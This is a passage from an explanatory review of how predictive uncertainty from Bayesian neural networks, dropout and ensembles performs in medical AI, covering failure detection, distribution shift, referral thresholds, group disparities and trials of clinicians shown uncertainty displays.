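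This advantage seems to hold on real scans. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), Zenk and colleagues tested ways to detect failed outlines on five public collections of three-dimensional scans. They compared a single network's softmax entropy with dropout and with ensembles of five networks, and combined the pixel values in several ways. Pairwise Dice between ensemble members worked best overall, and a single ordinary pass cannot provide this score because it produces only one outline. However, the ensemble's networks were trained separately, so the result is stronger evidence for having several outlines than for sampling weights around one solution.

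In *Estimating Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2020), Ng and colleagues compared Bayes by Backprop, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles for outlining the heart in MRI images. Ensembles generally did best, though not on images with heavy noise. With all the methods, higher uncertainty went with less accurate outlines. Having a person review the most uncertain 31% to 48% of images, depending on the method, could reduce the share of poor outlines to 5%. Reviewing images at random would have required checking 75% to 78% of them to reach the same level.

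The figures for random checks imply that about a fifth of the outlines were poor before review. A perfect signal would therefore have reached the same target with only about 15% to 18% of the images reviewed. Using uncertainty to choose images required far fewer reviews than choosing at random, but still two to three times as many as a perfect signal would have. Ng and colleagues did not test how well an ordinary network's softmax confidence would have flagged the poor outlines, so some or all of the saving might have been possible without sampling.

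Reviewers can save further time if they only have to check part of an image. In *Automatic segmentation with detection of local segmentation failures in cardiac MRI* (2020), Sander and colleagues trained a second network to find regions that needed correction, using pixel uncertainties from the network that drew the outlines. When they simulated an expert correcting those regions, the outlines improved significantly. Correcting real mistakes will improve any outline, so the method's practical value depends on how many regions the expert has to inspect and how many mistakes lie outside them.

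### When doctors need a measurement

Often the outline is only a step towards a measurement, such as the volume of a tumour. Pixel variances are not enough to give the variance of a volume, because they don't show whether pixels change together. If the network decides between inside (1) and outside (0) for each pixel, then

Var(volume) = Σ Var(pixel i) + Σ Cov(pixel i, pixel j)

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different pixels, and the covariance is positive if two pixels tend to fall inside the outline in the same passes. Suppose 10,000 pixels are each inside in half of the passes. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the volume is 50 pixels. If the passes include either all of them or none, it is 5,000. The map of pixel variances is identical in both cases.

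The outlines can also vary between passes while the measurement taken from them stays the same. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat. Suppose three passes put the chamber's full volume at 108, 120 and 132 millilitres and its volume after the beat at 54, 60 and 66. The outlines clearly differ, but the ejection fraction is 50% every time. A score based on pixels would flag this patient, even though the measurement the doctor needs barely depends on the sampled weights.

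The solution is to calculate the measurement for each pass and take the variance of the results. *Confidence Matters* (2026) does this for ejection fraction and heart muscle mass, using dropout, deep ensembles or test-time augmentation. The network was trained on 2,793 clinical heart scans from a London hospital trust and evaluated on two outside collections in which each person had two scans. Repeat scans are a good way to test precision without knowing the true value, but they cannot reveal a mistake that the network makes both times.

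### Equally accurate models, different patients at risk

*Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry et al., 2020) compared ensembles of recurrent networks, which process a patient's record in time order, with several Bayesian versions. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seed. The networks had very similar AUCs, log-likelihoods and calibration errors, but they predicted substantially different risks for some patients, which could lead to different decisions.

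Suppose blood pressure and a laboratory test predict death equally well, and one model relies on blood pressure while another relies on the test. Both models can be calibrated and have the same AUC. For a patient with dangerous blood pressure and a normal test result, the first model might give a risk of 40% and the second 10%. A hospital that used only one model would not know that its decision depended on which model it had.

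This is a good argument for reporting the between-pass variance, even if the variance doesn't find errors better than softmax confidence does. Disagreement between passes shows that the evidence leaves the patient's risk uncertain, but not which estimate is closer to the truth. Dusenberry and colleagues also found that giving distributions only to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the entries in a record, captured this variation more efficiently than an ensemble did.

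Larose, Archambault and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-task Bayesian model combining FDG-PET/CT imaging and clinical data*, used a Bayesian network to predict outcomes for 295 men with high-grade prostate cancer from scans and clinical records. They validated the network by comparing its performance with that of an ordinary version. The only significant difference was on one measure for one outcome, where the ordinary version did better. This shows that adding uncertainty reduced accuracy only slightly, but similar accuracy is not enough to validate a Bayesian network, because one with badly calibrated variance could pass the same test.

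### A limit on the loss, and the patients it leaves out

Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, tried to connect uncertainty and error mathematically. They used Bayes by Backprop to train a network to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 25 measurements from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They trained it on about 37,000 cases and tested it on 9,237.

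Let μ be the average predicted probability of death across passes and V the between-pass variance. The loss L is −log μ if the patient dies and −log(1 − μ) if the patient survives. Ruhe and colleagues proved that

−log(½ + ½√(1 − 4V)) ≤ L ≤ −log(½ − ½√(1 − 4V))

The proof needs only a short argument. Every pass gives a probability p between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. The average of p² is V + μ², and the average of p is μ. Therefore V + μ² ≤ μ, or V ≤ μ(1 − μ). Solving this for μ shows that a large variance keeps the average probability away from 0 and 1, which in turn limits the loss:

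| Between-pass variance | Possible average probability | Lowest possible loss | Highest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 100% | 0 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 1% to 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 11% to 89% | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 | 28% to 72% | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The bound holds when there are two possible outcomes and the loss is calculated from the average of the same passes used to calculate the variance. It doesn't require an accurate posterior or a network that has learned anything, and would hold even if each pass gave a random number between 0 and 1.

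Predictive variance offers no protection to the patients whose predictions a doctor would be most inclined to trust, because the loss can be anything when the variance is zero. A network that gives a patient a 0.1% risk of death in every pass has almost no variance, but its loss is 6.9 if the patient dies. The highest possible loss falls as the variance rises.

Ruhe and colleagues argue that the bound prevents a Bayesian network from making the very confident predictions that an ordinary network can make about patients very unlike those in its training data. That follows only if the variance is high for those patients, which the bound does not guarantee. They acknowledge that a network can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty when its approximation to the posterior is poor, so they also tested the variance on real patients.

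In that test, the most uncertain 20% of patients contributed about 20 times as much loss as the most certain 20%. The AUC was close to 1 for the most certain patients. The variance clearly followed the loss, but part of this was unavoidable because V cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). A patient with an average predicted risk of 1%, for example, cannot have a variance above 0.01. Most patients in the database survived, so the most certain group probably consisted largely of people at very low risk, whom an ordinary network could also have identified.

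Ruhe and colleagues made that comparison in an appendix. They tested how well the standard deviation across passes and an ordinary network's output probability each separated right predictions from wrong ones. The last column averages the share of flagged predictions that are wrong as more predictions are flagged, so it depends more on the cases flagged first.

| Signal | AUC for separating right from wrong | Average precision for finding errors |
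|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across passes | 0.837 | 0.326 |
| Ordinary network's probability | 0.797 | 0.377 |

The sampled weights gave a better ranking overall, but the ordinary network was better at putting errors near the top. A hospital with time to check only a few predictions might therefore prefer the ordinary network. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks may have made different errors, and average precision tends to be higher for a network that makes more of them. Comparing the standard deviation with the average probability from the same Bayesian network would have been more informative.

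Ruhe and colleagues also trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees, on the same records. Its loss was also concentrated among the patients for whom the Bayesian network was most uncertain. A hospital could therefore use the more accurate tree model for predictions and the Bayesian network's variance to flag those likely to be wrong. But the result also suggests that much of the variance reflects how hard a patient's outcome is for any model to predict, rather than gaps in what this particular network has learned.

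## Does the variance rise when patients or devices differ from the training data?

The variance usually rises when patients or devices differ from the training data, but often by less than the errors do. For some faulty inputs, the variance falls almost to zero. A hospital that installs a network developed elsewhere may have few labelled cases of its own to test the network on, so it would depend heavily on the variance as a warning.

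### Blood pressure in four outside data sets

Moulaeifard and colleagues trained blood pressure networks on PPG recordings from 1,158 surgical patients in VitalDB. They tested them on 144 other VitalDB patients and on four outside data sets:

- BCG has 3,063 recordings from 40 mostly healthy people in a laboratory.
- Sensors has 11,102 recordings from 1,195 intensive-care patients.
- UCI has 410,596 recordings from 10,793 people in an older hospital database.
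- PPGBP has 619 recordings from 218 people with cardiovascular disease, each only 2.1 seconds long.

Some of the networks predicted a noise variance as well as the pressure. For those that predicted only the pressure, the between-pass variance was the only uncertainty that Monte Carlo dropout could provide. The table shows these networks' median results over five training runs for systolic pressure at a dropout rate of 40%. The last two columns give the Winkler interval score for 95% intervals, where lower is better.

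| Test data | Average error (mmHg) | Between-pass standard deviation (mmHg) | Interval score | Interval score after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB, new patients | 12.4 | 1.9 | 403 | 83 |
| BCG | 10.6 | 2.5 | 306 | 77 |
| Sensors | 17.8 | 2.5 | 624 | 138 |
| UCI | 22.4 | 2.6 | 798 | 176 |
| PPGBP | 17.9 | 3.0 | 541 | 123 |

The intervals were far too narrow even for VitalDB patients. A standard deviation of 1.9 mmHg gives a 95% interval of about 4 mmHg either side of the prediction, but the average error was 12.4 mmHg. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, this interval contains the true pressure only about 20% of the time. For networks with the same dropout rate and a noise output, the intervals contained it 79% of the time without any correction.

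Temperature scaling reduced the score from 403 to 83, and conformal prediction and isotonic regression did about as well. The standard deviations had to be about eight times larger to match the errors. The improvement doesn't show that the between-pass variance distinguished easy patients from hard ones, because giving every patient the same interval would score about 74 if the errors were Gaussian.

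The between-pass standard deviation rose on all four outside data sets, by 30% to 58%. But it rose about as much on BCG as on UCI, even though the error was smaller than on VitalDB for BCG and 81% larger for UCI. The increase therefore seems to reflect that the recordings were different, but not how much worse the predictions had become.

Larger errors raise the interval score even when the intervals have the right width. After temperature scaling, the larger error on UCI would by itself have raised the score from 83 to about 150, but the actual score was 176. On PPGBP, the same calculation gives 120, close to the actual 123. The rescaled between-pass variance was therefore roughly large enough for PPGBP but too small for UCI.

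### Noise outputs and ensembles

The next table shows results for networks that also predicted a noise variance. Arrows run from new VitalDB patients to PPGBP, and all figures are in mmHg. Only the dropout row involves weight sampling. The ensemble has five networks.

| Method | Standard deviation between passes or networks | Total standard deviation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no dropout | – | 10.9 → 12.6 | 12.8 → 19.3 |
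| Monte Carlo dropout, 40% | 1.9 → 3.3 | 12.9 → 14.8 | 12.3 → 17.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.0 → 10.7 | 11.6 → 16.9 | 12.3 → 16.8 |

The single network's uncertainty estimate rose by 15%, while its error rose by 51%. Dropout's total uncertainty also rose by 15%. The part that came from variation between passes rose by 72%, but it was too small a share to raise the total much. The ensemble's total uncertainty rose more than its error (46% versus 36%), but on UCI it rose less (35% versus 54%).

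The random seed can affect the uncertainty estimate as much as a change of patients does. Across the five training runs, the single network's estimate had an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) of 4.8 mmHg, compared with a rise of 1.7 mmHg on PPGBP. A hospital could therefore install a network that gives lower uncertainty for unfamiliar patients than a network from another training run gives for familiar ones.

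Part of the error is probably a bias in one direction. The average systolic pressure was 115 mmHg in VitalDB, 134 in Sensors and 132 in UCI. A network that falls back on typical training values when a recording is unclear will usually underestimate the pressure of patients in Sensors and UCI. A larger variance widens the interval around the prediction but does not move the prediction closer to the true pressure.

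### When recalibration fails

Moulaeifard and colleagues fitted every correction to VitalDB patients. Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee does not apply to the outside patients, because they are not exchangeable with the VitalDB patients, but the corrections still usually helped. With 40% dropout and a noise output, conformal prediction improved the interval score from 166 to 139 on PPGBP and from 208 to 174 on UCI.

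Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both failed badly for the ensemble without a noise output. On VitalDB, the standard deviation across its networks' predictions was only 3.0 mmHg, so temperature scaling fitted a multiplier of between five and six. On PPGBP, the standard deviation was already 25.2 mmHg, which was large enough for an average error of 17.1 mmHg. The multiplier raised it to about 144 mmHg and worsened the interval score from 126 to 574. Conformal prediction gave nearly the same score, 576.

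Isotonic regression raised the score only to 168, because its upper limit on the variance prevented an absurdly wide interval.

The best method also depended on the data set. For systolic pressure, the best intervals came from combining conformal prediction with an ensemble on UCI and PPGBP, and with 4% dropout on BCG and Sensors. Moulaeifard and colleagues calculated margins of error by resampling recordings instead of people, which makes the margins too narrow for BCG, which has 40 people. A clinic would need labelled recordings from its own patients to choose a method.

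### A feature that never changed in training

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) followed up the earlier finding that Bayesian neural networks predict poorly under distribution shift when their weights are sampled thoroughly with Markov chains. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the sampled network was about 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one, but on heavily pixelated photographs it was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%.

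One cause is a feature that never varies in the training data. If an input is zero for every training patient, its weight always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, Bayes' rule leaves its distribution unchanged. The same is true of an input with any other constant value if engineers subtract its average, as they usually do, because the input then becomes zero.

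Ordinary training penalises large weights, so it moves the weight on an unused feature to zero, and the network ignores that feature if its value later changes. A Bayesian neural network instead multiplies the new value by weights drawn at random from the prior.

Suppose a blood pressure network contains this calculation, where x is a reading of stray light that was always zero in training:

pressure = 120 + 10 × ReLU(1 + wx)

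The prior gives w a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the training data have fixed all the other numbers. A new device then lets in some light:

| Stray light x | Ordinary network, w = 0 (mmHg) | Bayesian mean (mmHg) | Between-pass standard deviation (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 1 | 130 | 131 | 9 |
| 2 | 130 | 134 | 15 |
| 4 | 130 | 141 | 27 |

The mean rises because ReLU cuts off low values but not high ones. The variance rises too, which is useful if stray light distorts the pulse signal. If it doesn't, the higher mean makes a good prediction worse and the higher variance is a false alarm.

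The same thing happens when a weighted sum of several inputs is constant, even if each input varies. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image, this occurs when the sum is the same in every small patch of the training images. Noise breaks such patterns, and Izmailov and colleagues found it especially damaging.

Approximations that need less computation partly avoid the problem. On handwritten digits with added Gaussian noise, accuracy was 71% for an ordinary network, 63% for variational inference with independent Gaussians, and 43% for thorough sampling. Independent Gaussians usually cannot represent an unused combination of weights separately from the rest, so they don't reproduce its full prior spread. They can represent the weights on a single input separately, so they have the same flaw when that input is always zero in the training data.

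Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles start from ordinary training, which leaves their unused weights close to zero. This makes their predictions more robust, but it also means their variance would barely respond to the stray light. In the example, switching units off at random would give the same spread at x = 4 as at x = 0, so this input would not raise the variance even if the light did distort the signal.

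Izmailov and colleagues proposed two new priors. One, EmpCov, gives the first layer's weights the covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small number. A feature that never varied contributes nothing to Σ, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε. If ε is 0.0001 in the stray-light example, the between-pass standard deviation at x = 4 falls from 27 to 0.4 mmHg. On noisy handwritten digits, EmpCov raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 33% to 58%.

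The other, SumFilter, favours filters whose weights add up to nearly zero. Brightening every pixel by c changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, so these filters hardly react to a brighter image. The prior greatly improved results on brightened and foggy digits. Neither prior solves the problem completely. Both make the network less sensitive to unfamiliar changes, which suits harmless changes in brightness but not changes that doctors ought to know about.

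Small training sets make the problem worse because more combinations of inputs happen to stay constant. With 50 training digits, thorough sampling reached 53% accuracy and ordinary training reached 66%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

### Noisy images and impossible readings

A device fault can affect the images of an ordinary patient. Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, added noise to three collections of small medical images. Their Bayesian network calculates the variance layer by layer instead of sampling weights. When the network gave no answer for images whose variance exceeded a threshold, accuracy on the remaining images under Gaussian noise rose by an average of 24 percentage points on one collection and 16 on each of the others.

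Rejecting images at random would not have raised accuracy, so the variance carried information about errors. But the network left slightly more than half of the images unclassified. Ahmed and colleagues based one threshold on the median variance of correct predictions at the lowest noise level. A threshold at that median would reject half the correct predictions even on nearly clean images.

Extreme values in patient records can lower a network's uncertainty instead of raising it. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 588 features from two American databases. To imitate corrupted data, they multiplied one random feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. They tested whether uncertainty could separate the altered records from the originals. For most methods, including dropout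 and ordinary ensembles, the AUC fell well below 0.5 as the values became more extreme, so the networks were more certain about the corrupted records than about the originals.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose three passes give a feature weights of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and each pass converts weight times value into a probability of death:

| Recorded value | Probabilities in the three passes | Standard deviation |
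|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54%, 55%, 56% | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 82%, 88%, 92% | 4 percentage points |
| 100 | All above 99.999% | Practically zero |

As an input reading grows, the passes produce scores that differ more and more. These scores are then converted to probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, so eventually the passes give almost the same probability for an impossible reading. A predicted blood pressure has no such limit, so the same weights would make the passes' predictions differ more as the reading grew.

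Bayes by Backprop was one of two neural methods that did comparatively well in this test. But its AUC for predicting death was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.85 for most of the others. Ulmer and colleagues think it probably detected unusual records because it had fitted the training data poorly. Two simple models of the records, which did not predict death, also detected the corrupted values. For gross errors like these, a separate check of the inputs is probably a better safeguard than the variance.

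### Patient groups missing from the training data

Ulmer and colleagues also removed whole groups of patients from training and tested whether the uncertainty was higher for them. They worked with medical professionals to choose groups based on ethnicity, sex, type of admission and diagnosis. They also tested newborns in the database that included them. Newborns were the only group that the methods could reliably tell apart from the training patients, and they differed from those patients in the largest share of features.

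A failure to recognise a new group does no harm if the predictions for that group are still good. When Ulmer and colleagues trained on one database and tested on the other, most methods did not reliably flag the change, but predictions of death remained accurate. Emergency admissions were more worrying because predictions of death were worse for them, with an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.74, and uncertainty separated them from patients like those in the training data barely better than chance.

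Severe disease can also be rare in training data. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained networks on retinal photographs with no, mild or moderate disease, then tested them on 3,524 with severe or very advanced disease. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction over five passes. With dropout, all the remaining predictions were correct after about half of the test cases, the most uncertain ones, were referred. With an ordinary network, the same result required referring nearly 20 percentage points more.

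Variational inference did worse than the ordinary network here. With an independent Gaussian for each weight, it classified many severe cases as not threatening sight and assigned low uncertainty to these errors, so a specialist reviewing only uncertain photographs would not have seen those cases.

### Another country, hospital or organ

The methods ranked differently when Band and colleagues tested them on Indian patients instead of American ones. They trained the methods on 35,126 American photographs and tested them on 2,929 from India, which were noisier and taken with different cameras. The table shows each method's accuracy on all the photographs when none were referred, and on the remaining 30% when the most uncertain 70% were referred.

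| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Variational inference, independent Gaussians | 85.7% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Deep ensemble of three networks | 90.3% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% |

Dropout had the best accuracy on American patients, but its uncertainty was almost useless for choosing which Indian patients to refer. Referring 70% of them raised accuracy on the rest by only 1.4 percentage points, while referring at random would have left it about unchanged. Variational inference was the least accurate method before referral in both countries, but its uncertainty was much better at identifying wrong predictions on the Indian photographs.

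Band and colleagues emphasise the AUC. When they referred 70% of the Indian photographs, it fell from 94.0% to 65.3% with dropout but rose from 91.4% to 93.0% with variational inference. A fall in AUC after referral can be misleading, but the accuracies support much the same conclusion. A hospital that checked only performance before referral would have missed the problem, because dropout's AUC was higher in India than in the United States.

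The type of change also matters in pathology. Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues trained networks to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes (*Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, 2020). They tested the networks on slides from hospitals represented in the training data, from a new hospital and from patients with colon cancer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each group of slides.

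| Method | Familiar hospitals | New hospital | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.118 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.075 |

Thagaard and colleagues found that moving to a new hospital did not harm calibration, but moving to another organ made every method overconfident. Dropout was slightly worse calibrated than a single network on both the new hospital's data and colon cancer. The researchers had applied dropout only before the last layer, so the 50 passes shared nearly all their weights and may have been too similar to help much.

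They also tested whether low confidence could identify squamous cell carcinoma, a type of cancer absent from training. The AUC was 0.60 with dropout, 0.64 with a single network and 0.73 with the ensemble. To flag 95% of the tissue with the new cancer, a laboratory using dropout would also have had to flag 99% of the familiar tissue. Many of these tumours look similar to the familiar type, and the networks still detected the new cancer well, so some of their confidence was justified. But dropout's AUC rose only to 0.68 on the five cases that looked most different.

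Ensembles also did better in more recent work on pathology. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) tests foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides for general use. In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on one collection of lymph node slides, CAMELYON16, and tested them on another, CAMELYON17. The ensemble's uncertainty still helped to identify likely errors, while a single model's uncertainty was less dependable. Both collections contain lymph nodes from people with breast cancer, so the experiment tests a change of hospitals rather than disease.

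## Does acting on the variance make medical decisions safer?

Referring the most uncertain cases to a doctor can prevent many errors, but only if the doctor does better on those cases than the network. Few experiments have tested this with real clinicians. In a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists, those who saw the spread of predictions from 50 dropout passes made slightly fewer correct decisions overall than those who saw only the AI's advice.

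### Referring 200 scans out of 1,000

A clinic usually sets a variance threshold, accepts the network's result for scans below it, and sends the rest to a doctor. If the staff can read 200 of every 1,000 scans, the threshold is the variance that 20% of held-out patients exceed. The clinic then applies this threshold to a second set of patients and counts how many of the network's errors fall above it and how many fall below. Fixing the workload first also allows different methods to be compared at the same workload.

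Suppose a network makes 80 errors on 1,000 scans, and 48 of them are on the 200 scans with the highest variance. Referring those 200 scans would leave 32 errors among the other 800, a rate of 4%. Referring 200 scans at random would leave the rate at 8%.

The 48 errors don't simply disappear, because doctors make mistakes too:

| Doctors' error rate on the referred scans | Errors on the 200 referred | Errors on all 1,000 |
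|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 32 |
| 3% | 6 | 38 |
| 10% | 20 | 52 |
| 24% | 48 | 80 |

If doctors misread 3% of scans, referral cuts the errors from 80 to 38. The doctors make six of those 38 errors, and if they are equally likely to misread any scan, about five of the six will be on the 152 referred scans that the network had got right. If they read all 1,000 scans with the same error rate, they would make 30 errors, so referral spares them 800 readings but leads to about eight more errors.

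Doctors may have a higher error rate on the referred scans than they usually do. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) tests a network that estimates what share of a lung tumour's cells carry a protein called PD-L1. Pathologists disagreed most on the slides where the network's estimates were most uncertain. A clinic should therefore measure its doctors' errors on referred cases rather than on all cases.

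The threshold catches an estimated 60% of errors, but with 80 errors in the test set, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 71%. With only eight errors, the interval would be so wide that the estimate would be almost useless.

Some researchers choose the threshold without fixing the workload. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained five networks to outline infected tissue on MRI scans. Their uncertainty score is an entropy calculated from 30 dropout passes through each network, so it combines weight sampling with an ensemble. On validation patients, they looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of unreliable outlines it flags) and specificity (the share of reliable outlines it lets through).

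On 50 scans from two other hospitals, this threshold flagged 84% of the unreliable outlines and 20% of the reliable ones. That means it flagged about 22 scans and missed about three of the 19 unreliable outlines. That may be a good trade for planning spinal surgery, but a hospital without the staff to check 44% of its scans couldn't use it. Duan and colleagues also excluded 90 of the original 300 patients, including 18 with very small lesions, so the threshold might perform worse on unselected patients.

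They warn against using the same threshold with another scanner or network. In the blood pressure tests, for example, the variance between passes rose even on outside data with smaller errors. A threshold set at the first hospital would have sent more patients at the second to a doctor, whether or not they needed one.

### Patients whom one threshold fails

The error rate can be 4% across the 800 remaining scans but much higher for some groups of patients. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have a rare condition. Five of them have variance above the threshold and are referred to a doctor, and the network misses the condition in 24 of the other 45. More than half of those 45 patients get a wrong result that no doctor reviews, but the overall error rate is still 4% if the network makes only eight errors on the other 755 scans.

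*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in intensive-care data. Models that did well on standard measures could do substantially worse once they deferred their uncertain predictions. They often assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones, particularly for under-represented conditions. Lowering the threshold does little to catch confident errors, just as it would not catch the atrial fibrillation that a watch confidently misses. If the variance of an error is practically zero, the clinic can catch it only by referring nearly everyone.

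Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain why referral can help one group and harm another. They define a prediction's margin as the network's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. Referral removes predictions with margins close to zero. In the made-up example below, each group's margins follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the clinic refers every prediction with a margin between −0.5 and 0.5.

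| Average margin in the group | Accuracy before referral | Share referred | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 24% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 37% | 67% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 37% | 33% |

Accuracy rises most in the group where it was already highest. In the last group, the network is usually wrong, and it is wrong more often when it is more confident, so keeping only its more confident predictions lowers accuracy.

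Jones and colleagues found similar patterns in five data sets. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed. As the network referred more X-rays, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the group where it performed worst sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Most experiments used softmax confidence, and Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

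Training the network to be about equally accurate in every group largely solved the problem, because referral then improved accuracy in all of them. This training requires knowing each patient's group, and a hospital may not have recorded whether a patient had a chest tube.

Groups can also differ in how often they are referred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if uncertainty is higher in under-represented groups, the threshold means some people mostly get decisions made with the AI's help and others mostly get decisions made without it. This can matter under discrimination law.

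Whether patients with uncertain predictions are worse off depends on the care they receive. The Radiological Society of North America describes a retrospective Dutch study in which AI alone read the 38% of mammograms for which its predictions were classed as certain, and radiologists double-read the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more often in the uncertain group, which received the usual double reading. The strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double-reading everyone. In the certain group, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, so the women at a slight disadvantage may have been those whose mammograms no radiologist read.

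A clinic can look for such differences by reporting referrals and remaining errors separately for each group and predicted diagnosis. The standard fairness benchmarks for medical imaging give little guidance because, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), they don't include referral.

### Do clinicians decide better when they see the uncertainty?

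A clinic can show the doctor a prediction with its uncertainty instead of withholding uncertain predictions. Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested this with sampled weights in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025). Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI advice and 100 without.

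The AI was an image network with Monte Carlo dropout. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities from 50 passes, which had a narrow peak when the passes agreed and spread out when they did not. The network normally identifies 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers included extra mistakes, so its advice was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles.

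| AI's advice | Bottles | Correct decisions, advice only | Correct decisions, advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accept | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly reject | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly accept | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly reject | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Without AI, the pharmacists made the correct decision 91.3% of the time, so both kinds of help seem to have improved their decisions. Adding the histogram did not improve overall accuracy.

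Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to accept the wrong drug. The third row is weak evidence for this, because only 15 pharmacists in each group judged only two bottles. Its percentages amount to 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 out of 30 without it.

The first two rows are more informative. The histogram made pharmacists more likely to reject a bottle, whether or not it was correctly filled. That could still be worthwhile, since giving a patient the wrong drug is much worse than checking a bottle twice. But the trial contained far more misfilled bottles than a pharmacy would. If 1.5% of bottles were misfilled (the dispensing error rate that Lester and colleagues cite) and the AI's advice were always right, then for every 10,000 bottles, the histogram would catch about six more misfilled ones and cause about 500 more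 needless rejections. The real ratio could differ, because people behave differently when errors are rare.

Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds depending on the type of advice. But in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked eye movements in the same trial and found that showing the uncertainty made people look longer at the original images. They interpret this as extra mental work. Each group had only 15 people, so differences between individuals could explain some of these results.

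Showing the AI's uncertainty raises trust more easily than it raises accuracy. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports that a histogram of the AI's uncertainty increased trust in its recommendations. Duan and colleagues had nine physicians each judge 30 outlines of spinal tuberculosis, half of them with an uncertainty map. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds.

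The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher when they came with maps, 3.7 instead of 3.4, although the map did not change the outline. This is a little worrying, because a useful warning should lower trust in bad outlines as well as raise it in good ones. The study did not measure whether physicians corrected more mistakes. The map highlighted the region where the outline was wrong in four of five obvious failures, but five cases are too few to estimate how often it would do so.

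Uncertainty scores don't always stop experts from accepting wrong predictions. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a network's blood cell classifications, each shown with an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the experts to agree.

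Telling clinicians that the AI has declined to answer may even do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. If a referral notice doubled the doctors' error rate in the 1,000-scan example from 3% to 6%, the total would rise from 38 errors to 44. That is still far fewer than 80, but a clinic would not discover the effect by testing the network alone.

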